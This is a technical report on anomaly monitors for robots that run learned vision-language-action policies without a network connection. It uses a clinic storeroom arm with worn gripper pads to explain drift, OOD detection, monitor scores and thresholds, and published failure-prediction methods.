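# Anomaly monitors for robots that learn without a cloud connection

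## Robots that run and learn without a network connection

An anomaly monitor is a program that compares a robot's behaviour with a record of normal behaviour and raises an alarm, blocks a movement or stops the robot when the two differ too much. Monitoring is harder when a learned program produces the movements, because nobody can list in advance everything such a program may do. It is harder still after the robot leaves the factory, because lighting changes, tools wear and staff ask for new tasks, so a monitor that is never updated goes out of date. A monitor that updates itself on the robot can keep up, but it can also gradually come to accept behaviour that no person approved. If the robot has no network connection, engineers elsewhere will not see this happen.

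Most of the questions about self-updating monitors come up in the hypothetical case of a robot arm in a small clinic's storeroom. A nurse types a request, and the arm finds the saline or the box of syringes, grips it and sets it down in a tray by the door. The arm has no link to its maker. Over months of use, the two rubber pads on its gripper wear smooth. This kind of gradual wear is common. Items slip a little further between the fingers as the pads wear, until eventually the arm drops a glass vial.

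### Policy, monitor and fallback

The *policy* is the learned program that turns camera images, joint readings and instructions into movements. For the storeroom arm, it is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large neural network that takes in images and a written instruction and outputs movements as numbers. Such a model often computes movements in batches. *ExecuTorch-TensorRT* (Simpson, 2026), an article from teams at NVIDIA and Meta, describes a policy that returns a short plan of, say, 50 actions, called an *action chunk*. If the next chunk is not ready when the robot finishes the current one, it stops and waits.

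Chunks affect safety as well as speed. In the simplest arrangement, according to Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference*, a robot keeps carrying out its current chunk even after the gripper has missed the object. If the storeroom arm makes 25 movements a second, a chunk of 50 lasts two seconds, long enough to drop a vial. A monitor that checks only between chunks would not detect the drop until the chunk ended.

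The *monitor* is a separate program that checks the behaviour of the policy and the robot against a *reference*, the stored record or model of normal behaviour, to decide whether it is acceptable. The monitor is separate because a fault that spoils the policy's movements might also spoil the policy's own estimate of how well things are going. Some monitors only raise an alarm. Others, called *gates*, can block an action before the robot carries it out. A gate needs a *fallback* to replace the blocked action, which is a simple behaviour that engineers have checked separately, such as a controlled stop. In the storeroom, the policy reaches for the vial, the monitor measures how far the vial slips, and the fallback halts the arm with the gripper closed.

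### Two meanings of "offline"

In this report, *disconnected* means running with no network link to the maker or to a cloud service. Many people would call the storeroom arm "offline", but in machine learning that word also describes training on a fixed dataset gathered beforehand, while "online" learning means updating a model as new data arrive. A disconnected robot can therefore do online learning, and a connected one can run a policy that was trained offline. *On-site learning* means any change to a policy or a monitor that the robot itself computes from what it encounters in use.

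### Why makers put the policy on the robot

Delay is the usual reason for running a robot without a network connection. Simpson notes that a round trip to a server can easily take 100 milliseconds, and that the robot cannot always count on the link. The unreliable link is probably the more important problem, because an engineer can plan around a steady delay, but a link that drops out in the middle of a grasp leaves the arm with only part of its plan. On a ship or in a mine, there may be no usable link at all.

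Privacy is another reason, and a serious one in a clinic, where the arm's cameras may capture labels with patients' names. Vendors use privacy as a selling point. In March 2026, ASUS announced a desktop computer for running robot models and advertised private, local operation without the delay, bandwidth limits or recurring costs of a cloud service.

Until recently, a capable VLA needed more computing power than a robot could carry. Google introduced its first model for local use in June 2025, and Parada described it as independent of any data network. Its successor, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, came out in July 2026. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that many applications have to work without network delay or an internet connection, and that the model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.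 This adaptation counts as on-site learning only if the robot's own computer does the training, which Google does not claim.

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), gives no figures for memory or speed, but it does give success rates on robots introduced only in this late stage of training. On the Dexmate, success rose from 24.4% to 75.6% as the hours of data per task increased. On the SO101, it reached 53.3%. These are large gains over the previous version, which reached 33.3% on the Dexmate and 6.7% on the SO101. Even so, a quarter of attempts on the Dexmate still failed, which is a fair argument for having a monitor. The card lists weak performance on *out-of-distribution* (OOD) tasks as a known limitation. OOD means unlike the data on which the developers trained or calibrated a model.

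For memory and speed, a better example is Ash, a pair of compressed VLAs that the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released on 4 December 2026. Both are about 60% smaller than the model they started from, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, as EconoTimes reported in *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026). According to Multiverse's measurements, as relayed by the French site menow.fr, the version for varied one-armed tasks uses about 2.9 gigabytes of memory and takes a median of 230 milliseconds for each batch of movements on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory that fits inside a robot. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's board without an AI accelerator, the same model took 7.1 seconds, which is too slow for an arm holding a vial.

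Multiverse measured task success mainly in simulation. Ash completed 41.8% of attempts on a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, against 30.6% for the original. EconoTimes reports that a similar gain on simulated household tasks came mostly from the training data and only partly from the compression. None of this gives a success rate for a real storeroom, but it does show that a modern VLA fits on a cheap board. Compression is not the only way to make one fit. Simpson reports fitting a policy of 3.6 billion parameters on the 8-gigabyte Jetson with better software alone, and running another, NVIDIA's GR00T 1.7, at about 200 milliseconds per chunk.

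The monitor also has to fit in memory. On these boards the processors, cameras and all the models share the same memory, so the policy leaves less for the monitor. A monitor that learns on site also needs room for its training data.

### The case for a server

Some researchers doubt that the policy should run on the robot. In *Offload or Overload*, a study from Microsoft and UC Berkeley, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 on several computers to control a pair of small arms. The arms had 70 seconds to pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box, and each computer got twenty attempts. With the model on a cloud-class A100 processor, over a fast link, 80% of attempts succeeded. A Jetson Thor, a large onboard computer that uses a lot of power, did equally well. On the older Jetson Orin AGX, success fell to 30% because the model ran too slowly. The A100 produced a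 chunk of movements in about 60 milliseconds, the Thor in 144 and the Orin in 440. On the Orin, the arms ran out of movements before the next chunk arrived, so they moved in jerks and fumbled the tape.

Power use is another drawback of onboard computing. Pohland and colleagues estimate that removing the large computer from a battery-powered mobile robot would let it work several hours longer. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) cites earlier work in which onboard computing cut operating time by up to about 45%. In the paper's own measurements, a powerful nearby server responded up to three times faster than a Jetson Thor, including the Wi-Fi delay.

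The battery argument does not apply to the storeroom arm, which a technician can plug into the wall. The Orin result comes from one model with one set of software, and the newer compilers and compressed models suggest that the gap for small boards is closing. The same study also measured drawbacks of using a server. When Pohland and colleagues added network delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way to a nearby server, success on the tape task fell from 80% to 70%, a difference of two attempts if they again made twenty. A stronger processor made up for the loss. Lossless video from three cameras took about 100 megabits a second, and heavier compression, which discards some of the picture, lowered success.

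So delay alone is a weak reason to avoid a server in the same building, but a fairly good reason to avoid one far away. A clinic could put a server in its basement and stay disconnected in the sense above, since no data would leave the building and no outside help would come in, but the arm would then depend on the clinic's Wi-Fi. *VLA Handover* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which a small VLA on the robot passes control to a larger one on a server only when the small one is likely to fail. The failure predictor is in effect a monitor. A disconnected arm could carry the same predictor, but with no larger model to call, it would have to switch to its fallback.

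### What a disconnected robot loses

The greatest loss for a robot without a network connection is the experience of other robots. Sunday, a company that builds a household robot, reported seven failures in 785 attempts at folding laundry (*ACT-2 Preview*, 2026). The company says its robot is not yet dependable because of difficult cases that show up only after many runs. If the storeroom arm failed at the same rate, about once in 112 attempts, and made ten fetches a day, it would fail roughly once every eleven days. A hundred connected arms would have about nine failures a day, and each arm could benefit from all nine. A monitor that has to tell failures from successes using only one arm's history will have very few examples of failure for a long time.

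A robot without a network connection also loses access to remote reviewers. In Sunday's evaluation, one trained annotator graded each fold, a second checked the grade, and a review lead settled disagreements. In the storeroom, the only reviewer is the nurse who wants the saline. She can tell whether the right box arrived, but probably not whether the robot's grip was sound.

Faults also take longer to fix in a disconnected robot. Sunday says it retrains its model quickly as failures surface and sends each improvement to the whole fleet. The maker of a disconnected arm has to wait for somebody to report a fault, then send a technician with the new software. Until then, the arm keeps its fault or, if it can learn on site, makes its own correction, which nobody at the company has seen.

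Google DeepMind advises customers to use several layers of safety with its on-device model: a reasoning model that judges whether an action makes sense, low-level controllers that avoid collisions and limit force, and hardware safety mechanisms. Parada writes that Google's current reasoning model for robots, which can stop a robot when a person comes too close, is available through Google's online services. A disconnected robot would need a local substitute for that reasoning layer, and the monitor is the natural candidate.

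### Which part learns

On-site learning can change the policy, the monitor or both, and the risks differ.

If only the policy learns, the monitor is a *frozen monitor*, trained before deployment and never changed afterwards. As the pads wear, the policy settles on a firmer squeeze that keeps the vials in place. The monitor's reference contains nothing like this squeeze, so the monitor may well raise alarms about a sensible adjustment. However, its standard stays where the maker set it, so an inspector who checked it on delivery would find the same standard a year later.

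Now suppose only the monitor learns. The policy still grips as it did on the first day, but the vials slip further, and the monitor updates its reference to match. There are fewer false alarms, but the arm has become worse at its job and the monitor now treats that worse performance as normal.

When a robot and its anomaly monitor both learn, neither provides a fixed baseline for measuring changes in the other. If the robot's arm gradually squeezes cartons harder, each small increase becomes part of the monitor's baseline, and the arm may be crushing cartons before any single increase looks large.

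### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Four quantities describe how well a monitor works, and the worn pads can illustrate all four. Suppose the maker recorded many good fetches with new pads and found that items slipped 1.0 millimetre on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 0.2 millimetres. Those two numbers are the reference.

A monitor computes a *score* for how suspicious behaviour is. Here the score can be the number of standard deviations above the average, so a fetch with 1.5 millimetres of slip scores (1.5 − 1.0) / 0.2 = 2.5. Working monitors use more elaborate calculations based on camera images, forces or the policy's internal numbers, but the resulting score is used in the same way.

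The *threshold* is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. With a threshold of 2, the fetch that scored 2.5 sets off the alarm, but a fetch with 1.3 millimetres of slip does not, because it scores 1.5.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. If the arm makes 200 good fetches and the monitor raises an alarm in 5 of them, the rate is 2.5%. The rate excludes bad fetches, so a monitor that never raises an alarm has a perfect false-alarm rate even though it is useless.

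*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen failing episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. For example, a monitor might give two failed fetches scores of 3.5 and 1.8, and three successful ones scores of 0.4, 1.1 and 2.5. The failure at 3.5 scores higher than all three successes, and the failure at 1.8 scores higher than two. That is five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't help a buyer choose a threshold. At a threshold of 2, this monitor misses one of the two failures and raises a false alarm on one of the three successes.

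Then the pads wear. After some months a good fetch slips 1.2 millimetres on average, with the same spread, and every item still arrives whole. A change in the robot, its surroundings or its policy is *drift* when it makes the reference out of date. The old threshold of 1.4 millimetres is now only one standard deviation above the average. If the slips follow a bell curve, about 16% of good fetches will set off the alarm, or 32 in every 200, and a nurse who has to clear that many false alarms will want to turn the monitor off. Moving the reference to 1.2 millimetres brings the rate back down to where it was, but it also raises the alarm threshold from 1.4 millimetres to 1.6. The update doesn't establish whether a glass vial is safe at 1.6 millimetres of slip, which depends on the rubber and the glass. If no authorised person or pre-approved test has established this either, the new limit is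 an *unvetted change*.

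## Unusual, unfamiliar, failing and dangerous behaviour

The slip score in the storeroom measures how unusual a fetch is. The clinic has a different worry, which is whether the arm is about to drop a vial or hit somebody. Engineers often use the first as a stand-in for the second, because unusual behaviour is easier to measure than danger. The substitution fails often enough that four terms need separate definitions:

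- An action is *anomalous* if it is rare relative to a reference.
- An input is *OOD* if it is unlike the model's training or calibration data.
- An episode is *failing* if it does not achieve its task.
- A state is *dangerous* if it can lead to injury or damage.

Behaviour can be unusual, unfamiliar, failing or dangerous without being any of the other three. Suppose the storeroom monitor's reference covers the arm's movements and the slip in its gripper, and the policy's training data included dropped items and people standing near the shelves.

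| What happens | Anomalous | OOD | Failing | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painters turn the white walls green, and the arm delivers as usual | No | Yes | No | No |
| A packet of gauze falls back onto the shelf, and the arm picks it up again and delivers it | Yes | No | No | No |
| The arm smoothly grasps and delivers gloves of the wrong size | No | No | Yes | No |
| The arm delivers the right box along its usual path, a few centimetres from a nurse's face | No | No | No | Yes |

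A monitor that treats anything unfamiliar as dangerous would stop the arm every time after the painters' visit, but would raise no alarm as the arm swung past the nurse.

OOD is the least settled of the four terms. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that researchers have not agreed on a precise definition, and they separate two ideas that often share the name. One is a shift in the data as a whole, as when a delivery drone trained on daytime images flies at night. The other is the range of inputs on which a particular model is competent. Even if the data has not shifted, a model can fail on a rare input because the training data held too few examples of it. For instance, the storeroom arm may fumble an odd-shaped bottle that its policy saw only three times in training.

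### Anomalous compared with what

Behaviour is anomalous only relative to a chosen reference, set of features and time span. The fetch with 1.5 millimetres of slip set off an alarm when compared with the maker's record of new pads. Compared with a record made after months of wear, the same fetch scores only 1.5 and passes. If the monitor tracks only the arm's joint angles, the fetch is normal under either record, because the slip happens between the fingers.

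The time span matters just as much. Say the pads are supposed to be new, and twenty fetches in a row each slip 1.3 millimetres. Each fetch scores 1.5, so a monitor that judges fetches singly raises no alarm. But the average of twenty independent fetches should have a standard deviation of 0.2/√20, or about 0.045 millimetres, compared with 0.2 for a single fetch. The run's average is therefore almost seven standard deviations above normal.

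What counts as normal also changes over the course of an episode. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors on six simulated control tasks. As a check, the researchers labelled everything after a certain moment in fault-free runs as faulty. Eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect this nonexistent fault because their scores drift as an episode goes on. A fairer test compares each score with the score at the same moment of a matching fault-free run. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), an earlier benchmark by the same researchers, this correction cut one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. A high AUROC in a brochure is therefore hard for a clinic to interpret without knowing which comparison produced it.

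### Predicting the danger directly

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) argues that a monitor could predict danger directly instead of checking whether an input is familiar, since unfamiliar inputs need not be dangerous. The researchers begin with a standard exercise in which a small neural network pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. A run counts as safe if the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations at each setting. At many settings, the motion was very different from the training runs but the pole stayed up. The network did worse at higher gravity and at some pole lengths, so unfamiliarity had some bearing on safety, but it was a poor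 guide to which runs would fail.

Their monitor needs a safety rule written as a formula that measures the margin by which the robot obeys it. In the storeroom, the rule might be that the gripper stays at least 30 centimetres from any person over the next five time steps. A learned predictor forecasts the next five states from the last five. If the closest forecast distance is 42 centimetres, the margin is 12 centimetres. The monitor raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than an allowance for its past errors. With an allowance of 15 centimetres, it would raise an alarm here.

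The allowance comes from *adaptive conformal prediction*, a statistical method that adjusts to the errors it observes. The allowance C is set so that a share 1 − δ of past errors falls below it, and δ changes after every step:

δ(next) = δ(now) + 0.005 × (0.1 − e)

Here e is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. A miss (e = 1) lowers δ by 0.0045, which makes the allowance larger. A success (e = 0) raises δ by 0.0005, which lets the allowance shrink slowly. Over a long run, the error stays within the allowance about 90% of the time, whatever the data look like.

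That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because with these settings the proven minimum over T steps is 0.9 − 21/T, or 79.5% for 200 steps. It is also an average, so the misses can cluster at the worst moments. In the paper's plots, the measured rates drop suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

A large allowance also produces many false alarms. To limit them, Lin and colleagues save the cases that the predictor got badly wrong, group similar ones and train an extra predictor for each group. The monitor uses whichever predictor best fits the current conditions and keeps the old ones, so it does not lose what it learned earlier.

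The method was tested on two simulated cars. *Recall* is the share of real violations that the monitor caught, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that were justified. In the first test, a small car drove round a square of corridors, using 21 laser rays to sense the walls. With five rays missing, recall rose from 48% with a plain forecast to 94% with the full method, while precision fell from 100% to 76%. In the second test, a race car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track met up to five. Recall rose from 82% to 98%, and precision fell from 71% to 59%, so about four alarms in ten were false. Warnings came nearly five steps ahead, the most that the forecast allowed.

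Much of the gain in the corridor depended on learning from the new condition. With five rays missing, the adaptive allowance alone caught only 56% of violations. A monitor of this kind may therefore miss many violations just after something changes.

### When the forecast is wrong

Lin and colleagues also made the test easier for the monitor by assuming it had exact information about the map, the car's position and every obstacle. The missing laser rays disrupted the program that steered the car, but the monitor still received exact positions. The storeroom monitor would have to locate the nurse with cameras, and the conditions that disrupt the policy might well disrupt the monitor too.

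For a robot that relies on cameras, the forecast usually comes from a *world model*, a learned program that predicts how a scene will change after an action. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show that a world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome. They trained one for a simulated car on data in which the car never entered one of two forbidden areas. When the model forecast a drive into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot. A monitor that relied on this forecast would have approved the drive.

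One way to detect unfamiliar states is to train several predictors, measure how much they disagree, and treat strong disagreement as a failure to avoid. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found two problems with this method. In a driving simulation, a slippery patch made the car travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors were all wrong but still agreed with one another, so the disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. In a simulated task with a robot arm, the method gave the fewest failures under changed conditions, but it classed so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

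Cao and Bansal instead compare each forecast with what the cameras show a moment later, and make the monitor more cautious as the measured error grows. They tested this on replayed movements of a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the best rival method prevented half as many failures as theirs. However, their method has to observe an error before it can react, and a single error may be enough to break a vial. They also say that it offers no formal guarantee of safety.

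Predicting failures also requires examples of them. The dustpan monitor learned from 350 successful and 150 failed attempts, which people produced by steering the arm. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also trains its monitor on successes and failures, so that it can forecast the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. At about one failure every eleven days, the storeroom arm would take more than four and a half years to collect 150 failures by itself. The maker would have to stage them, and could stage only the failures that somebody had thought of.

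Lin and colleagues are right that an unfamiliar input is not in itself a hazard. The later work suggests using measures of unfamiliarity more narrowly, as a rough guide to how far to trust a forecast of danger, though the slippery patch shows that even this guide can fail.

### Anomalies in the order of events

Some faults leave every single reading looking normal. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, causes the same error in picture after picture, while ordinary sensor noise varies at random. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, built tests around this difference. They added random noise to a simulation and then, partway through, changed only how each noise value depended on earlier ones:

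noise(now) = φ × noise(one step earlier) + a new random value

When φ is zero, the noise values are independent, and when it is near 1, each value stays close to the last, so the noise changes slowly. The researchers kept the overall size of the noise the same, so the anomaly was in the order of the values.

PEDM, a leading detector at the time, predicts the next state from the current state and action and measures the error. In the simplest test, the observations consisted of noise alone. PEDM did about as well as random guessing, with an AUROC of 0.51 when each value depended on the one before and 0.50 when it depended on the value two steps back. The researchers' own detector, DEXTER, scored 0.89 and 0.83. It takes a window of ten readings, computes statistics such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values, and checks whether they are unusual. A version that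 adds up the evidence over time raised an alarm after about 20 steps in the first case and 28 in the second.

DEXTER did better on some tests, but PEDM did better on older ones with severe, sudden faults in a cart-and-pole simulation. There, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.0, and DEXTER between 0.55 and 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both kinds of detector together. All of their tests were in simulation.

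Delayed observations are even harder to detect, because an old camera picture still looks normal. When Mittag and colleagues delayed the readings in a simulated moon landing by up to ten steps, detectors that judge one state at a time scored about 0.5. So did DEXTER, probably because a delayed series has much the same peaks and averages as the original. PEDM did best, at 0.73, because it compares each change of state with the action that should have caused it. In a simple video game, DEXTER did better than PEDM, scoring 0.64 against 0.54. A detector that uses a window of readings can therefore still miss a fault in timing.

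DEXTER is also slow, taking a median of 18 milliseconds per step across the six tasks and 117 on the video game. An arm that makes 25 movements a second has 40 milliseconds for each, and the monitor shares its computer with the policy.

### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can watch the policy's inputs, its internal activations (the network's intermediate calculations), its actions, or the outcomes in the room. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) propose watching inputs, internal states and outputs together, over the present, the recent past and the near future. They argue that one wrong output rarely causes an accident, because industrial systems are designed so that no single fault can. This does not hold for the storeroom arm when it is holding a vial, because a single mistaken command to open the gripper can cause an accident.

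Kaakai and Raffi describe an input monitor for a Renault program that inspects welds. The monitor raises an alarm when a photograph is too dark, too bright or too blurred. An independent laboratory tested it on 11,000 images. It caught between 90% and 100% of the degraded ones, depending on what was wrong with the image, and between 68% and 79% of its alarms were correct. An alarm counted as correct if the image was poor, whether or not the program misjudged the weld. In the storeroom, such a monitor would detect a failed lamp but miss the gloves of the wrong size, because the picture of them is clear.

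The policy's internal activations, which it computes anyway, can show signs of trouble before the arm fails. But they also change when the scene or the wording of a request changes. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that alarm thresholds set on familiar episodes can become unreliable under such shifts, so that warnings come late or not at all. Painting the walls green could therefore make this kind of monitor unreliable even if the arm still worked normally.

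Actions are closer to the physical risk, but a policy may have several good ways to do the same thing. It might reach round a bottle on the left in one attempt and on the right in the next. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that the actions of such policies can vary greatly from one moment to the next, so a large change is not proof of a fault. But a policy that switches sides mid-reach may hit the bottle. Commands can also differ from what the motors do. In one of the faults that Mittag and colleagues simulated, a motor stuck while the log kept recording commands, so a monitor that read only the commands would have missed the fault.

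The clinic cares about outcomes, but by the time a sensor confirms that a vial has fallen, it is too late for an alarm to help. A record of successful deliveries also omits the near miss with the nurse, which matters if the monitor later learns from episodes marked as successes. Some tests of robot policies now score safety separately from task success. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses one of these, VLA-Arena, which measures safety as an accumulated cost. To do the same in the storeroom, the maker would have to measure the distance between the arm and the nearest person on every fetch, including successful ones.

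## How a monitor scores behaviour and decides to raise an alarm

The slip score in the storeroom uses one measurement and a hand-picked threshold of 2. A VLA gives a monitor far more data, including camera images, thousands of internal activations and a new plan of movements every second or so. The monitor still has to reduce all of this to one number, and that number still needs a threshold for raising an alarm.

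Researchers have proposed many scores, and for a clinic the most practical difference between them is the data they need. Some need only recordings of successful episodes, which a maker can collect fairly quickly. Others also need recorded failures, which are much scarcer.

### Distance from familiar activations

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a set of readings lies from the average, allowing for the way the readings usually vary together. Suppose a monitor tracks the weight of each item and the force of the grip, and expresses both as standard deviations from their averages. Heavy items normally get a firm grip, so the two readings have a correlation of, say, 0.8. For two readings a and b with correlation r, the squared distance is

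d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

A heavy bag of saline in a firm grip might have a = 2 and b = 2, which gives d² = 1.6 / 0.36, or about 4.4. The same bag in a weak grip has a = 2 and b = −2, which gives d² = 14.4 / 0.36 = 40. So d² is nine times as large for the bag that the arm is about to drop, even though each reading in both fetches is two standard deviations from its average. A monitor that used only the size of each deviation would give both fetches the same score.

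With more than two readings, the formula becomes d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ). Here x is the list of current readings, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the readings vary separately and together.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to the activations just before a VLA's last layer. The method runs the policy's training data through the finished policy once and stores the averages and covariances of these activations. Each movement in a chunk has its own activations, so the monitor computes a distance for each movement and keeps the largest. Many VLAs produce a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them step by step, so the activations differ from run to run even when the image is the same. The monitor avoids this by always starting from the same random numbers.

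The preparation took about an hour for one task and required no recorded failures. Computing this score and a second one, which compares successive plans, then added only 1.3% to the time per chunk for π0.5 and 2.2% for a smaller policy, X-VLA. Those figures come from an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card that ran the extra calculation alongside the policy. A small onboard computer may have no spare capacity for that, but few other scores need less computation.

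The distance works best when the policy keeps retrying the same movement or falls back on a default movement that does not fit the scene. It can miss a policy that stops confidently or does not follow its instruction, because the activations may look normal. In the storeroom, it would probably miss the wrong-sized gloves.

### Novelty and indecision

*Random network distillation* measures novelty with two small neural networks. The first, g, has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but consistent. Engineers train the second, f, to copy the first on observations from successful episodes. The score for an observation o is the distance between the two outputs:

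s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

The second network is trained to copy the first network's output, and the score measures the difference between the two outputs. The score is low for familiar observations and higher for unfamiliar ones, because the second network has had no relevant training on those.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that combines this score with a measure of the policy's indecision. At each step, the policy generates a batch of possible plans for the same scene, and the monitor estimates their *entropy*, which is higher when the plans are scattered over more options. Eight plans have an entropy of 1 bit if they split evenly between reaching left and right of a bottle, and 3 bits if they head for eight different places. Variance would be a worse measure because it can be large even when the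 plans split between just two sensible routes on opposite sides of the bottle.

FIPER adds up each of its two scores over the last few steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. It needed 50 successful episodes for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Averaged over three simulated and two real tasks, it caught 92% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful episodes. That result used a type of threshold that the method's guarantee on false alarms does not cover. With a type the guarantee covers, FIPER caught 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful episodes.

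FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, so it misses failures that raise only one of them, such as a confident mistake in an unfamiliar scene. Römer and colleagues also tried raising an alarm when either score was high. With a fixed threshold, this caught 93% of failures, but false alarms rose to 57%.

The novelty score could run on the storeroom arm, since it needs only two small networks. The entropy score would be harder to run there because it needs many plans at every step. Römer and colleagues used small policies trained for single tasks, but when Seligmann and colleagues drew 32 plans per step from a VLA, the calculation was too slow for real-time use even on the RTX 5090.

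### How probable is the scene?

A density model estimates how probable an observation is, given the successful episodes in its training data. One kind, the *normalizing flow*, learns a reversible function that reshapes the data into a bell curve. The slip example contains a very simple one: z = (x − 1.0) / 0.2 turns a slip of x millimetres into a position on the standard bell curve. The probability density of x is then

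p(x) = p(z) × |dz/dx|

The last factor, here 5, corrects for the stretching. The score is −log p(x), which is about −0.7 for a slip of 1.0 millimetre and 2.4 for a slip of 1.5 millimetres. A flow used in practice does the same with hundreds of numbers and learns the function from data.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, train a flow on image features and robot readings from successful demonstrations. Their monitor, FAIL-Detect, uses the squared length of z as its score and leaves out the stretching factor, which is hard to estimate for large inputs. The two slips above would score 0 and 6.25. On an A6000, a workstation graphics card, computing the score took at most 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for a competing method that samples 256 plans.

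Xu and colleagues tested several scores and measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Guessing gives 50%. The best score in each test had an average balanced accuracy of about 75% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A maker has to choose one score in advance, so it should expect somewhat lower accuracy. They also noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images. A monitor like that could miss that a robot is holding the wrong item if the grip is normal.

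*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for VLAs that uses a narrower input. A separate program, SAM2, outlines the relevant objects in the video, and the monitor samples points inside the outlines. A flow then estimates how probable the motion of those points is, given the robot's joint positions and the task. The flow learned from 50 successful demonstrations per task.

The researchers staged three faults in simulation: a gripper that stayed open, an object that slipped, and a book carried towards the wrong compartment. AUROC here measures how well a monitor's score separates moments after the fault from normal moments. RC-NF's AUROC was 0.93, 0.92 and 0.97 on the three faults, and FAIL-Detect's was 0.79, 0.67 and 0.66. The slipping test most resembles the storeroom case, but it cut the gripper's friction to zero instantly, whereas rubber pads wear down over months.

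RC-NF responds within 100 milliseconds on an RTX 3090, an older desktop card. In the tests on a real arm, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the first box around the tracked object, so a disconnected arm would need a local replacement for Gemini. Each task has its own threshold, so someone must record demonstrations before the monitor can score a new kind of task. Because the monitor tracks only positions and motion, it would miss an arm that cracked a vial by squeezing too hard.

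### Plans that contradict each other

Many robots make a new plan before they finish the current one, so they have two plans for the next few moments. The two may conflict, as when a policy switches sides of a bottle mid-reach. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use such contradictions in a monitor called Sentinel. At each step the policy generates a batch of plans. The monitor computes a statistical distance D between the old and new batches over the period where they overlap, and adds up the distances since the start of the episode:

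η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

The running total also reveals a robot that jitters slightly all the way through, even if no single distance stands out.

Seligmann and colleagues use a cheaper version that needs only one plan per step. They average the differences between the old and new positions and divide by the distance that the new plan covers, because a small mismatch matters more in a slow, precise movement. Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 30, 32 and 34 centimetres along the shelf. If the new plan says 30, 32 and 33, the average difference is 0.33 centimetres, the plan covers 3, and the score is 0.11. If the new plan says 30, 28 and 26, the average difference is 4, the plan covers 4, and the score is 1. A single change of plan is normal, so the monitor smooths the result:

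smoothed(now) = 0.9 × smoothed(before) + 0.1 × latest

This score requires only successful episodes and almost no extra computation. But the plans must overlap, so it cannot work on an arm that finishes each chunk before planning the next.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either the plan disagreement or the Mahalanobis distance crosses its threshold. The researchers evaluated the two scores separately and together, using precision averaged over all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. On a kitchen task with π0.5, disagreement alone scored 0.99 and distance alone 0.62. On a drawer task with X-VLA, distance did better, at 0.90 against 0.83. The combination was more consistent across tasks, but on the kitchen task it scored 0.74, well below disagreement alone.

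A policy can also follow a bad plan consistently. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, Sentinel's disagreement score caught only 44% of them.

### Judging progress

To catch consistent mistakes, Agia and colleagues added a *vision-language model*, a general model that can answer questions about images or video. Its input is the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It generates an assessment of the robot's progress, then outputs "ok" or "failure". In the same simulated tests, the two monitors together caught 93% of failures, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, the disagreement score caught eight of ten failures, the vision-language model caught nine, and the two together caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs.

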